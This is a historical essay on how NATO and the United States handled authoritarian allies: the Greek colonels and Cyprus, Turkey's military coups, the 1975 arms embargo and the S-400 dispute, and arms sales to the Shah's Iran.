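On 21 April 1967, a few weeks before an election, army officers led by Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos seized power in Athens. They said they were saving Greece from communism. They arrested thousands of people, imposed martial law and censorship, and banned long hair for men and miniskirts. Amnesty International soon published evidence that the police were torturing prisoners. Denmark wanted NATO's foreign ministers to take up the coup that spring, but the allies dealt with the matter privately and made no public comment.

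The United States withheld tanks, aircraft and other heavy equipment from its military aid to Greece but kept sending some spare parts and ordnance. The State Department's *Minutes of the National Security Council Review Group Meeting* record how Stuart Rockwell, a department official, explained the decision at the White House two years later. Officials had worried that tanks with American flags on them might parade through Athens on behalf of what could turn out to be a fascist government. They only later came to see the embargo as a way to push the colonels towards constitutional rule. Rockwell admitted that it had not been very effective.

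By then the United States had suspended $52.6 million worth of equipment but delivered $100 million worth in grants and another $47 million from surplus stocks, so the regime was missing only about a quarter of the aid. Washington had also released some heavy arms after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. The first consignment was to include two minesweepers and 60 aircraft, according to Time's *Greece the Ultimate Symbol*. The embargo was weak leverage. It made more sense as a gesture to the American public and Congress, which seems closer to its original purpose.

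Officials at the meeting discussed releasing the arms in stages, in return for political reforms. Frank Shakespeare, who ran the US Information Agency, objected that this amounted to asking the regime to bring itself down. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, thought that if the attempt failed, the United States would probably resume deliveries anyway. A threat to keep withholding the arms was therefore unlikely to move the junta, whose survival was at stake.

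The Council of Europe, a separate organisation for democracy and human rights, went further than NATO. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece, and the council's human rights commission found that the regime practised torture. In December 1969 the Greek government withdrew from the council to avoid a vote on its suspension. The case may have had some effect before then. McClelland (1969), in *Letter From the Deputy Chief of Mission in Greece*, wrote that trouble at the council had made the regime "more gun-shy" about political trials. He mentioned its decision not to execute Alexander Panagoulis, who had tried to assassinate Papadopoulos, but acknowledged that this might be a tactical retreat. The council could risk a break with Greece more easily than NATO could because it had no bases there to lose.

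### The footnote of September 1970

In the summer of 1970 Denmark questioned in NATO whether Greece was fit to be a member. Papadopoulos responded by putting off further constitutional steps until the allies had settled the matter. Secretary of State William Rogers (1970), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Greece*, rejected that link. He had already decided to resume arms shipments, but first wanted something to show Congress and the allies, such as an end to martial law or a date for municipal elections. In August, after the Greeks announced the release of 500 prisoners, he asked for only one of the two.

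He got neither. In a telegram from the ambassador, Henry Tasca, Papadopoulos appears angry that the Americans were behaving like Danes. He asked how Denmark, with one regiment, could have so much influence, and used the agreement Washington had just signed with Franco's Spain as an argument for accommodating his own dictatorship. The United States ended the embargo anyway on 22 September, saying that it had decided entirely on strategic grounds. Time's *Greece the Ultimate Symbol* reported that the first consignment was to include two minesweepers and 60 aircraft.

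American officials had chosen the date to avoid upsetting a compromise inside NATO. An alliance report recommended immediate arms sales to Greece and Turkey. The Greek government threatened to leave if the allies did not approve the report, while Denmark and Norway opposed it. *How to Deal with Authoritarianism Inside NATO* (Samp, 2017) describes how the two countries eventually agreed to record their objections in a footnote and let the report go forward. This gave the colonels the alliance's endorsement while allowing the Danish and Norwegian ministers to show their parliaments that they had dissented.

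Samp thinks NATO should have stayed out of decisions about arming Greece, which seems right. Individual governments sold or gave the arms, and those that wanted to supply Greece could do so without NATO's approval. The report therefore added little to Greek defences, but it made Danes and Norwegians party to a policy their governments opposed.

### The case for silence

According to *A discordant Note* (Pedaliu, 2011), all the allies except Portugal disliked the Greek regime, but they disagreed about whether NATO should do anything. Manlio Brosio, the secretary-general until 1971, and his successor Joseph Luns worked to keep the subject off the agenda, with American, British and West German support. Walt Rostow, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, had argued that it was time to "separate our NATO relationship from our disapproval of domestic Greek politics".

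NATO had serious military reasons to tolerate the junta. The Soviet fleet in the Mediterranean was growing, and Western navies lost bases after Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and Dom Mintoff won office in Malta in 1971. Greece bordered three communist states and supported the US Sixth Fleet. Kissinger told the 1969 meeting that he had been "horror-stricken" to learn, while planning for a Middle East crisis, that Greece was the only possible staging site in the Mediterranean. The alliance was also still recovering from France's withdrawal from its integrated military command in 1966, and Brosio did not want to give another member a reason to follow.

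The fear of setting a precedent shielded Greece as well as Portugal. Samp calls Greece, Portugal and Turkey a "package deal". Each additional dictatorship therefore made it harder to discipline any of them, which strengthened the argument for patience.

McClelland argued, more hopefully, that the allies could influence the colonels only by keeping them in the alliance. His own letter suggests that this influence was small. When the previous ambassador warned Papadopoulos that his methods could cause friction in NATO, Papadopoulos replied, "Well, too bad for NATO, until it changes its ideas."

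The fear that Greece would leave NATO was probably exaggerated. The colonels hinted at better relations with Moscow, but they had justified their coup by the communist danger and relied on American protection. In 1969 Rockwell thought they would probably not deny the United States the use of their facilities, because doing so would weaken their own security. In December 1973 Tasca and the Dutch ambassador in Athens agreed that leaving the alliance was the last thing the regime would do.

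### Objecting at Lisbon and at Copenhagen

When NATO's foreign ministers met in December 1970 to discuss arms control, they spent much of the time arguing over where to meet next. Secretary General Manlio Brosio had agreed with the Portuguese on Lisbon, and the ministers kept to that choice although Canada and Denmark preferred Ankara. Three months later, the Turkish army forced out Turkey's government.

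At that meeting, in June 1971, the Danish foreign minister spoke about democratic principles without naming anyone. His Norwegian colleague, Andreas Cappelen, whom the Nazis had tortured during the war, said he regretted that Greece had made no meaningful progress towards restoring democracy, and appealed to Portugal to reconsider its policies in Africa. The Portuguese minister accused him of repeating enemy propaganda, and the Greek delegate defended *démocratie à la grecque*. No other minister joined in. Brosio closed by calling the discussion "useless, futile and, I think, dangerous".

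Samp considers the speech a failure that isolated Norway and changed neither regime. Samp is right about the regimes, but Cappelen was also addressing neutral states. He told the Norwegian parliament the following January that public criticism helped convince African governments that NATO did not support Portugal's wars. He was later reassured that UN resolutions had begun to blame "some members of NATO" instead of the alliance as a whole. Cappelen had an interest in thinking his efforts worthwhile, and the Organisation of African Unity still took the choice of Lisbon as an endorsement of the wars. But if he was right, open dissent protected the alliance's reputation a little, whereas Brosio expected it only to do damage.

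Van der Stoel, who had investigated the junta's abuses for the Council of Europe, became Dutch foreign minister in May 1973. Unlike the activists on his party's left, he wanted both the Netherlands and the dictatorships to stay in NATO. Before the ministers met in Copenhagen that June, he sent the relevant part of his speech to the Dutch embassies in five sympathetic countries and let the Greek government learn that he would not name it. At the meeting, he argued that the allies could hardly demand more freedom in the East unless they all upheld it at home, and that NATO needed popular support as well as weapons.

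Six foreign ministers, including those of Italy and Canada, endorsed Van der Stoel's remarks. As usual, the communiqué did not mention the issue, but Luns confirmed to the press that the ministers had discussed members' failure to respect the treaty's democratic principles. This had not happened before at that level. The small achievement owed much to careful preparation and the junta's growing troubles. That month, Van der Stoel also let a Dutch company sell munitions to the Greek air force because he wanted NATO's southern flank to stay strong.

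His most important argument was about Greece's value as an ally. In London later in June, he told British ministers that the allies' silence was reducing support for NATO among Greeks as well as the Dutch. The colonels presented themselves as indispensable to the defence of the Mediterranean, but some of their own naval officers had mutinied in May. If repression was dividing the armed forces, the allies were losing some of the military strength they had kept quiet to preserve.

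### A home port near Athens

In February 1972 President Richard Nixon approved a plan to base a US Navy carrier, six destroyers and support ships permanently in the Athens area, so that crews could live near their families and the navy could keep two carriers in the Mediterranean with a smaller fleet. The destroyers arrived that September, with 2,000 personnel and 1,250 dependants. The carrier was to follow, which would have brought the total to about 7,100 service members and 3,800 dependants.

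In *Letter From Secretary of Defense Laird to Secretary of State Rogers*, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird assured Rogers that "we have already paid the major political price" for the project. He was thinking mainly of Congress, though he also considered Soviet objections and expected some incidents between Greeks and American sailors. He did not ask how a later Greek government might see the arrangement. A later government's judgment is the easiest consequence for a patron to overlook, because nobody can hold the patron to account while the dictatorship lasts.

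On 17 November 1973 the army crushed a student protest at the Athens Polytechnic. Eight days later Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, the head of the military police, overthrew Papadopoulos and installed a more repressive regime. *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, an official Defense Department history, reports that State Department officials thought moderates would probably restore democracy before long, and that more defence aid to the junta would harm relations with its successors. James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, postponed the carrier's move in March 1974 but maintained the rest of the relationship. On 26 June he told the Senate that Greece "remains an effective member" of the alliance on the military side.

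### Cyprus, July and August 1974

Cyprus had been independent since 1960. About four fifths of its people were ethnic Greeks, and most of the rest were ethnic Turks. Its president, Archbishop Makarios, had publicly favoured union with Greece but resisted it in practice. Ioannidis hoped union would calm the discontent that had brought down Papadopoulos. To bring it about, he used the Cypriot National Guard, about 10,000 troops under 650 Greek army officers. On 2 July Makarios, counting on NATO to restrain Athens, announced deep cuts to the guard and told most of those officers to go home. On 15 July the officers attacked his palace. He escaped, and the junta installed Nikos Sampson, a former gunman whom no foreign government recognised.

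A 1960 treaty gave Greece, Turkey and Britain the right to intervene in Cyprus if they believed its constitution was under threat. Turkey cited the treaty when its troops landed on 20 July. The junta could not organise a response, and within days it handed power to civilians. Konstantinos Karamanlis, a conservative former prime minister and a critic of the colonels, came back from exile to lead the government. After peace talks failed, Turkey attacked again on 14 August and took nearly 40 per cent of the island. More than 200,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes. On the day of the second attack, Karamanlis announced that Greece was pulling its forces out of NATO's military command, though it remained a member of the alliance. The forces did not return until 1980.

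Samp estimates that NATO lost 300,000 troops, which looks too high, since the Defense Department counts 121,000 in the Greek army. Either figure is large compared with the handful of American ships that the junta had let in. In *Memorandum From A. Denis Clift of the National Security Council Staff*, written under President Gerald Ford, Clift warned that the Pentagon was considering ending the home port arrangement for these ships. The destroyers among them then met nearly a third of the US Navy's destroyer commitment to NATO in the Mediterranean.

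### Why Greece left the command

Samp attributes the withdrawal to Greek resentment that the allies had neither stood up to the colonels nor prevented the clash with Turkey. She concludes that putting strategy ahead of values had "backfired". The Defense Department's account emphasises only the clash, blaming Washington's decision not to press Turkey to remove its troops.

The timing supports the Defense Department's account. Karamanlis had the same reasons to resent the allies' indulgence of the junta when he took office on 24 July as he did three weeks later, but he withdrew Greece from NATO's military command only on the day of the second Turkish offensive. He was in no position to fight Turkey, and leaving the command was a way to respond to public anger without going to war.

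NATO tolerated Portugal's dictatorship for twenty-five years, and the larger allies protected it more faithfully than they protected the Greek colonels. Yet when the regime fell in April 1974, the new government stayed in the alliance and let the Americans remain at Lajes, so toleration did not lead to withdrawal where there was no crisis like Cyprus. Turkey had no complaint about a junta, but it closed American intelligence sites in 1975 after Congress cut off its arms supplies over Cyprus. Cyprus was probably enough by itself to cause Greece's rupture with the alliance, though the rupture might have been milder if Greeks had trusted the United States more.

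Washington's toleration of the junta also affected how Greeks interpreted its actions. During the crisis, Kissinger tried to favour neither side and refused to work for Ioannidis's removal, partly because he feared a nationalist successor. Greeks might have accepted this as caution from a government that had kept its distance from the colonels. After the arms shipments and the home port, many saw it as complicity, first with the junta and then with Turkey.

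The causes are harder to separate because the junta helped bring about the disaster. Ioannidis needed a triumph abroad because he had so little support at home, so the crisis grew partly out of his regime's lack of legitimacy. American indulgence may also have encouraged him. In late 1973, State Department officials observed that his circle believed the United States needed Greece at least as much as Greece needed it. In June 1974, they knew he was considering a coup in Cyprus and had Tasca warn against it, but they were unsure whether the warning was strong enough.

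Harsher treatment probably would not have stopped Ioannidis. The embargo had not swayed Papadopoulos, and when an American messenger told Ioannidis after the coup that Washington opposed any change to Cyprus's constitution, he knocked over a table and broke a glass. The better argument for keeping a distance was the one State Department officials had made in 1973, that it would give the next government less to hold against the United States, whether or not it changed the junta's behaviour.

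### What Greeks thought

The evidence on Greek opinion is poor. McClelland wrote in 1969 that many ordinary people, "perhaps even a majority", did not find the regime too bad, while intellectuals firmly opposed it. His account was an embassy's impression of a police state, where people had good reason to be careful about what they told foreigners. The Defense Department describes the population as largely pro-American and says the junta depended on Washington's backing for its legitimacy. If so, the junta benefited from Greek goodwill towards the United States, and the United States had a lot of that goodwill to lose.

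Samp reports that anti-American and anti-NATO feeling lasted long after 1980 but gives no polling figures. Even with surveys from after July 1974, it would be hard to separate anger about the junta from anger about Cyprus. Elections give a rough indication. Andreas Papandreou's socialist party, which campaigned against NATO and the American bases, won about 14 per cent of the vote in November 1974 and 48 per cent in 1981. But its voters had many domestic reasons for supporting it, and in office Papandreou kept Greece in the alliance and let the bases stay.

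In November 1999 President Bill Clinton told an audience in Athens that when the junta took power, the United States had let its Cold War interests prevail over its obligation to support democracy, the cause it was fighting the Cold War for. The statement was more an acknowledgement than a formal apology, and it came twenty-five years after the junta fell. Demonstrators fought the police in the city during his visit, many of them angry about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia that spring.

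## Whether military governments kept their commitments: Turkey

Greece needed Turkey's agreement to bring its forces back into NATO's command, because the allies take such decisions unanimously. Turkey's elected governments withheld their agreement for years. In October 1980, a general who had seized power five weeks earlier gave it. This counts against the assumption that military rulers make worse allies than politicians do. Turkey's army removed governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, so its record allows a comparison of military and elected governments within one country.

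Reliability involves three separate questions: whether a partner keeps its formal promises, whether its policy stays steady on matters no promise covers, and whether its regime lasts. Turkey is a test of only the first two, because its state and army outlived every change of government. The Shah's Iran is the harder test of the third.

### What the alliance had at stake

Turkey shared a border with the Soviet Union and controlled the Straits, the only route from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. *NSSM 227*, the Ford administration's August 1975 review of relations with Turkey, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, lists 460,000 Turkish troops on active service, including 376,000 in the army. The figure of 750,000 given elsewhere is hard to reconcile with this unless it includes reserves. Turkey's army was the second largest in NATO, after that of the United States. Turkey had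 assigned all its land and air forces to the alliance, except one new army facing the Aegean.

The United States also had about two dozen installations in Turkey. The air base at Incirlik had the only American-owned refuelling facilities in the eastern Mediterranean, and a depot at Iskenderun held about a fifth of American fuel storage in the entire Mediterranean. Other sites were used to listen in on Soviet military activity across the border.

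Turkey depended on the United States even more heavily. Over 25 years the Americans had provided more than 90 per cent of its military equipment and trained more than 18,500 of its military personnel. Turkish officers therefore had a professional reason to protect the alliance, whatever they thought of democracy. Officials in the Ford administration considered them more committed to ties with the United States than Turkey's civilian politicians were.

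### The interventions of 1960 and 1971

Early on 27 May 1960, Colonel Alparslan Türkeş announced on the radio that the armed forces had taken over "to prevent fratricide", as Zurcher recounts in *The Second Turkish Republic, 1960–80*. The declaration also affirmed Turkey's loyalty to NATO and to the Central Treaty Organization (CENTO), a weaker regional pact with Britain, Iran and Pakistan. That morning a member of the new military council repeated the assurance to the American embassy. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the coup records that the State Department suggested continuing relations without a formal announcement. The United States recognised the new government on 30 May.

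The officers kept their word, and in 1961 they even objected when Kennedy's officials suggested cancelling the deployment of American Jupiter nuclear missiles, which the overthrown government had agreed to host. They hanged the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes, and two of his ministers before handing power back to civilians that autumn.

The coup eventually affected Turkish policy, though not through anything the officers decided about NATO. Officials in the Ford administration believed the coup had set off a surge of nationalism, broadened political debate and so contributed to later restrictions on American forces. The new 1961 constitution gave trade unions, students and the left more freedom, and many of them disliked the American bases. In 1964 President Johnson warned Turkey not to use American weapons for a landing on Cyprus, which made Turkish leaders of every kind doubt their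 ally. From 1966 the two governments negotiated almost continuously over the bases, while the number of Americans in Turkey, including families, fell from about 22,000 to 13,000.

In March 1971 the high command forced out Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel by memorandum. Civilian cabinets then governed under the generals' supervision, though Carpenter calls the result outright military rule. These cabinets kept every alliance commitment but were no easier to deal with over the bases. Military negotiators had provisionally agreed on many of the details by June 1971, but the hardest issues remained open. When formal talks began in 1973, the Turkish side reopened points that the negotiators had already settled.

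Washington got one concession that Demirel had found politically impossible. In June 1971 the new prime minister, Nihat Erim, announced a ban on growing opium poppies, which President Nixon wanted because much of the heroin in American cities came from Turkish opium. Farmers hated the ban, and Bülent Ecevit, whose party won the most seats in the 1973 election, lifted it in July 1974. Erim could agree to an unpopular ban because he did not answer to voters, but this also meant that the ban had few defenders once voters had a say again.

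The Turkish army also had no settled view. Esen argues in *Civil Military Relations in Turkey* that rival ideological factions divided the officer corps and that frequent purges changed which factions had influence. Just before the 1971 memorandum, the high command headed off a coup by radical officers whose civilian allies wanted a much more independent foreign policy. NATO dealt with the faction that won. A patron that relies on an army's loyalty therefore depends partly on the outcome of internal struggles it can barely see.

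### The embargo and the closed listening posts

The worst breach between Turkey and the United States came under elected governments on both sides. Ecevit's coalition ordered the invasion of Cyprus in July 1974, and 30,000 to 40,000 Turkish troops took part, using American weapons. Many members of Congress thought Turkey had broken the American law limiting the use of such weapons, and a total arms embargo took effect on 5 February 1975 over the objections of Ford and Kissinger.

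American intelligence agencies predicted the Turkish response accurately. The Office of the Historian's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum*, written that month, forecast that Turkey would retaliate in stages, starting with privileges and then installations that mattered to the United States but did little for Turkish defence. The agencies expected Turkey to stay in NATO, partly because the military, "still the final arbiter of power", would be very reluctant to cut ties with the West.

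In June the Turkish government declared that the 1969 agreement covering the bases was no longer valid, arguing that the United States had broken it first by ending military aid. Demirel, back in office at the head of a coalition, delayed further action, hoping Congress would relent. On 24 July the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 to keep the embargo. Within a day Turkey had put the American installations under its own command and ordered the most sensitive ones to stop operating.

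Time's *Turkey Eyeless in Ankara* reported 25 installations, of which seven were basic facilities and 18 were support stations. Cebeci (2026), in *Middle Power Agency*, gives 21, with 5,000 personnel. The difference probably comes from how each counts the support stations. Until then the network had monitored Soviet nuclear explosions, missile launches and radio traffic between aircraft and their bases. According to Time, it had also detected nuclear warheads on Soviet freighters heading for Egypt and Syria during the 1973 Middle East war.

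Satellites could replace much of this, but none at the time could stay over a launch site for hours to record the signals a rocket sends back during a test. The closures also silenced a radio station at Kargaburun that helped American missile submarines fix their positions. The US Department of State's *Restrictions on US Military Activities Kargaburun and Izmir* (1975) records that the Turkish General Staff conceded the station might not be an intelligence site, but said it did not directly serve Turkey's defence.

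Turkey let the main work at Incirlik continue because it regarded the base as a NATO installation. It thus kept its obligations to the alliance while suspending those to the United States, and it had a legal argument for doing so. The NATO treaty did not protect the United States' bilateral arrangements with Turkey. Because the retaliation was limited, the two governments could still repair relations.

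A military government would probably have invaded Cyprus too. Ford's officials described Cyprus as a national cause that successive Turkish regimes had pursued at the expense of relations with Washington. In 1975 the military establishment as a whole wanted to keep the American connection, but some officers were among the loudest in demanding strong action. Elections mattered more to what followed the invasion than to the invasion itself, since Demirel's partners and rivals were competing to look tough, while a Greek-American lobby was pressing members of Congress.

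The embargo failed to change Turkish policy in Cyprus. Time's *American Notes A Victory*, published that October, described a settlement as more remote than ever. The embargo did weaken the Turkish forces that NATO relied on. By August the air force was stripping some aircraft for parts to keep others flying. Earlier in the year, senior officers had reportedly expected to run short after seven to ten days of fighting with Greece.

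The House reversed itself on 2 October 1975 and voted 237 to 176 to ease the arms embargo, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *House lifts arms ban on Turkey*. In March 1976 Kissinger signed a new defence agreement that promised four years of aid, but Congress never approved it, and the listening posts stayed shut until after Congress ended the embargo in 1978.

Cebeci regards the episode as a success for Turkish bargaining. During the embargo, Turkey hosted the Soviet premier, accepted about $650 million in Soviet economic assistance and let Washington worry about the consequences. This reading is partly persuasive. The essay also calls the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, both in 1979, the decisive catalysts for Turkey's rehabilitation. They help explain the generous defence agreement of March 1980, but not the end of the embargo, which preceded both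 events.

### How Greece returned to NATO's command

Greece began asking to rejoin NATO's military command soon after the Cyprus crisis, but a dispute with Turkey over the Aegean stood in the way. Before 1974 NATO had given Greek commanders responsibility for almost all of the Aegean's airspace, nearly up to the Turkish coast. Greece wanted its old area back, while Turkey wanted the airspace divided differently before Greece returned. Its veto over Greece's return was Turkey's best bargaining advantage, and neither Ecevit nor Demirel would give it up.

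A concession to Greece would have done either Demirel or Ecevit serious political damage. By 1980 Demirel led a minority government that needed the votes of an Islamist party hostile to the West. On 5 September that party and Ecevit's together removed his foreign minister, whom the Islamists accused of being too pro-Western. The government was too weak to protect its foreign minister, so it was unlikely to make a concession to Greece.

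A week later General Kenan Evren took power. In his first statement, he said Turkey would remain loyal to its alliances, including NATO. General Bernard Rogers, the American supreme commander of NATO forces in Europe, then negotiated with him soldier to soldier. Under the Rogers agreement, Greek forces would return at once and the allies would settle the Aegean boundaries afterwards. NATO approved the arrangement on 20 October.

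Evren had no coalition partners to satisfy, and he had banned the politicians who would have criticised him. He also needed American aid and foreign acceptance. His government brought into force the defence agreement that Demirel's government had signed in March, so Washington kept the agreed terms on the bases and also got the concession over Greece. An elected government might eventually have given way, since the invasion of Afghanistan had made everyone more anxious to repair NATO's southern flank, but it could hardly have done so in five weeks.

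Turkey did not get the command arrangements that were supposed to follow its concession, because Papandreou, who became Greece's prime minister in October 1981, rejected them. Evren later complained that he had relied on Rogers's word as a soldier. Greece had already rejoined NATO's military command structure, so Turkey could not use its veto again. Unlike Erim's poppy ban, which ended when elected politicians returned, Evren's concession survived because his successors had no means of undoing it.

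### The price in Europe

Evren's regime arrested far more people than the military had in its earlier interventions. The totals most often quoted in Turkey are 650,000 detentions, some 50 executions and 171 deaths from torture. The generals dissolved parliament, closed all the parties and allowed only a controlled election in 1983.

Western Europe reacted much as it had to the Greek colonels. The European Community froze an aid package, and the Council of Europe's assembly refused to seat a Turkish delegation until 1984. In 1982 Denmark, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands and France brought a human rights case against Turkey. Unlike the colonels, Evren kept Turkey in the council. The parties settled the case in 1985 after Turkey promised, among other things, to move towards ending martial law.

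What pressure there was on the regime came from European governments, while the United States, the ally with the most leverage, rewarded it. Cebeci contrasts Washington's near silence when the army overthrew an elected government with the 1975 embargo, which punished Turkey for an operation abroad. MERIP's *Turkey and US Strategy in the Age of Glasnost* (1989) adds that economic and military aid increased after the coup and that American facilities in Turkey expanded. The United States had lost Iran as an ally and Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, so American officials were reluctant to start another dispute with Turkey.

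Repression under Evren that looked like a domestic matter in 1981 probably made Turkey a more difficult ally decades later. According to many accounts of the Kurdish movement, torture in the military prison at Diyarbakır drove recruits to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which began its insurgency in 1984. Thirty years later, the United States fought the Islamic State in Syria alongside a Kurdish-led force with links to the PKK. This became one of the most bitter disputes between Washington and Ankara until the partnership effectively ended in January 2026. Evren alone can't be blamed for the dispute, because the causal chain is long and the Kurdish conflict was much older than his government.

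### What larger samples show

Political scientists disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies than non-democracies. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, by Brett Ashley Leeds (2003), found that when war called on members of alliances from 1816 to 1944 to act, they failed to do what their treaties required about a quarter of the time, and non-democracies failed more often than democracies. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, by Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004), found that democracies were less likely to join wars in which their allies were fighting. Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that shifting majorities make democratic policy inconsistent. Both findings can be true, because a democracy that promises little can stay out of a war without breaking its word. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, by Leeds, Michaela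 Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009), studied alliances between 1919 and 1989. It found that non-democracies became more likely to abandon an alliance when a new leader drew support from different groups than the last one, but democracies did not. Turkey's coups are an exception, since each replaced the people in charge but left the treaties in place. The general figures may also be a poor guide to the Cold War. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018), found that states honoured 66 per cent of their commitments before 1945 but only 22 per cent from then until 2003.

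### The Russian missiles

In 1975 American analysts doubted that Turkey would seriously consider buying arms from Moscow, because they thought it would gain little from depending on the Soviet Union. In 2019 Turkey received the S-400, a Russian air defence system, while it was helping to build the F-35, an American-designed stealth fighter. American officials feared that Russia could use the S-400's sensors to learn how to detect the F-35.

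Whether Turkey is an authoritarian regime today is disputed. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has led it since 2003. International observers of the 2023 elections found that limits on the media gave him an "unjustified advantage", but the opposition won major cities in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026) reports that the authorities have since jailed Istanbul's mayor, perhaps Erdoğan's most popular rival, and that a court has removed the leader of the main opposition party. Erdoğan had earlier weakened the military's power to restrain Turkish policy. After a failed coup in 2016, his government purged the armed forces, removing many officers who had served with NATO.

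Turkey's purchase broke no obligation under the North Atlantic Treaty, which does not forbid members to buy weapons from a rival. But a partner can honour its treaty and still make a choice that endangers technology the others share with it, so whether its policy is steady needs to be tested separately from whether it keeps its commitments.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019. Turkish companies had been making more than 900 parts and stood to lose over $9 billion in projected work. The United States still stores six aircraft that Turkey owns and apparently still holds the $1.4 billion Turkey paid. Congress then barred any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400, and in December 2020 the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Turkish defence procurement agency. These penalties were more precise than the 1975 embargo because they withheld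 the technology at risk without grounding the Turkish air force. Turkey did not close American installations in response, but it kept the missiles for more than seven years.

At the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026, President Trump again offered to lift the sanctions and sell Turkey the aircraft. That month the State Department told members of Congress that Turkey had "not yet met" the legal conditions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Greenland to Spain* calls Turkey the member that most allies distrust and says it has access to Washington because both presidents like personal, transactional politics.

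On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the Russian S-400 system, but the Turkish defence ministry did not immediately comment (Holland and Pamuk 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). Two days later Turkish officials said only that talks were continuing (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*). Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said that the two sides had discussed where the missiles might go.

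The law requires the administration to certify that Turkey no longer possesses the S-400, has given credible assurances that it will not accept the system again and has taken no other Russian equipment that would endanger the F-35. The administration must then wait 90 days before it can waive the ban. Senator Chris Coons argues that moving the missiles elsewhere would not remove the risk to American technology. One reported destination is the United Arab Emirates, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a transfer there might raise questions about the security of American military technology in that country.

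## What was lost when a partner regime fell: the Shah's Iran

Iran's ties to the United States depended on one man, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, and most of them disappeared within weeks after he fled in January 1979. Turkey, like Iran, had a large army and a long Soviet border, but its alliances survived three military interventions because each new government inherited the same army, foreign ministry and reasons for wanting American protection.

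A partnership with a ruler depends on his authority and survival, whereas one with a state rests on officials, officers and parties who have their own stake in it and will remain when the leader goes. Legally there is no difference, since the agreements the Shah signed bound Iran. The practical test is who would argue for keeping the tie if the ruler left. In Turkey, the generals would have. The State Department's *Airgram From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State* reported that every traditional rival for power in Iran had "fallen by the wayside". The embassy was describing stability, but the lack of rivals also meant that nobody with his own following could take over the relationship.

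In a March 1978 letter printed in *A Few Thoughts About Iran*, Senator William Proxmire asked the State Department what plans it had in case the Shah died suddenly. Proxmire did not know that the Shah had cancer and was hiding it. Byrne (2019) recounts in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* that the State Department's intelligence bureau had described the Shah the year before as "in fine health" and expected Iran to face few difficulties until at least the mid-1980s.

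### From the 1953 coup to the 1972 promise

In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddegh, the prime minister who had nationalised Iran's British-owned oil industry. The Shah, who had fled abroad, returned with much more power. From then on his opponents could call him a foreign creation.

Formal treaties added little to Iran's security. In 1955 Iran joined the Baghdad Pact with Turkey, Iraq, Pakistan and Britain. The United States encouraged the pact and sat on its committees but never became a full member. Iraq's monarchy fell in 1958, the new government soon withdrew, and the pact was renamed the Central Treaty Organization (CENTO). The 1959 agreement between Washington and Tehran was meant to reassure the remaining members, but it did not commit the United States to defend Iran automatically. The Shah therefore looked to weapons for security.

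The Americans also asked the Shah for things that hurt him at home. In 1964 he got parliament to extend legal immunities to American military personnel. An American memorandum from the time, reproduced by Bahai Library Online, acknowledges that he did this at American insistence and that the measure was highly unpopular and put his domestic position at considerable risk. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric, denounced the law as a surrender of independence, and the Shah sent him into exile.

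American officials regularly cut back the Shah's military plans until the end of the 1960s, according to *The Crisis in Iran* (Mansur 1979), an article by a former State Department official writing under a pen name. Then Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971. President Nixon, who still had an army in Vietnam, wanted regional allies to defend themselves with weapons they paid for, and Iran had the oil money. The Defense Department doubted that Iran needed so many arms, but the embassy, the State Department and the CIA replied that refusing would reduce Washington's influence. The embassy warned in *Telegram 3144 From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State* that the Shah would take a refusal as a "personal affront".

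Nixon settled the argument over arms sales to Iran in May 1972, when he promised the Shah in Tehran that he could buy any American arms he wanted short of atomic weapons. Kissinger (1972) turned the promise into instructions in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The United States would sell Iran its newest fighters, the F-14 and F-15, once it was satisfied that they worked, and would supply laser-guided bombs and more uniformed technicians. In general, decisions about what to buy "should be left primarily to the government of Iran", which in practice meant the Shah. The Pentagon could still give technical advice, but it could no longer question whether Iran needed a weapon or could operate it.

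Washington thus gave up its main source of leverage before it had asked for anything. When oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, the Shah was among the leaders pushing them up. *Beyond the Blank Cheque* (McGlinchey and Moran, 2016) reports that Nixon told his treasury secretary, William Simon, not to criticise the Shah in public.

### An arsenal Iran could not run alone

Iran's purchases of American arms rose from about $150 million in 1971 to around $3 billion in 1973. Between 1970 and 1978 the Shah ordered roughly $20 billion worth, by the usual estimate, though much of it never reached him. McGlinchey and Moran list 80 F-14s and a $3.8 billion contract for 160 F-16s among the orders.

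James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, warned President Ford in May 1975 that Iran could not absorb weapons at this rate. He called its military supply system "a shambles" and said that trained people were scarce and corruption was endemic. The Pentagon study he was summarising was milder when it appeared that August, recommending no major change beyond better planning and oversight. Schlesinger had evidently made his summary harsher to counter Kissinger. But Kissinger controlled the review that followed and widened it into a general study of arms transfers, which came out a year late and changed nothing.

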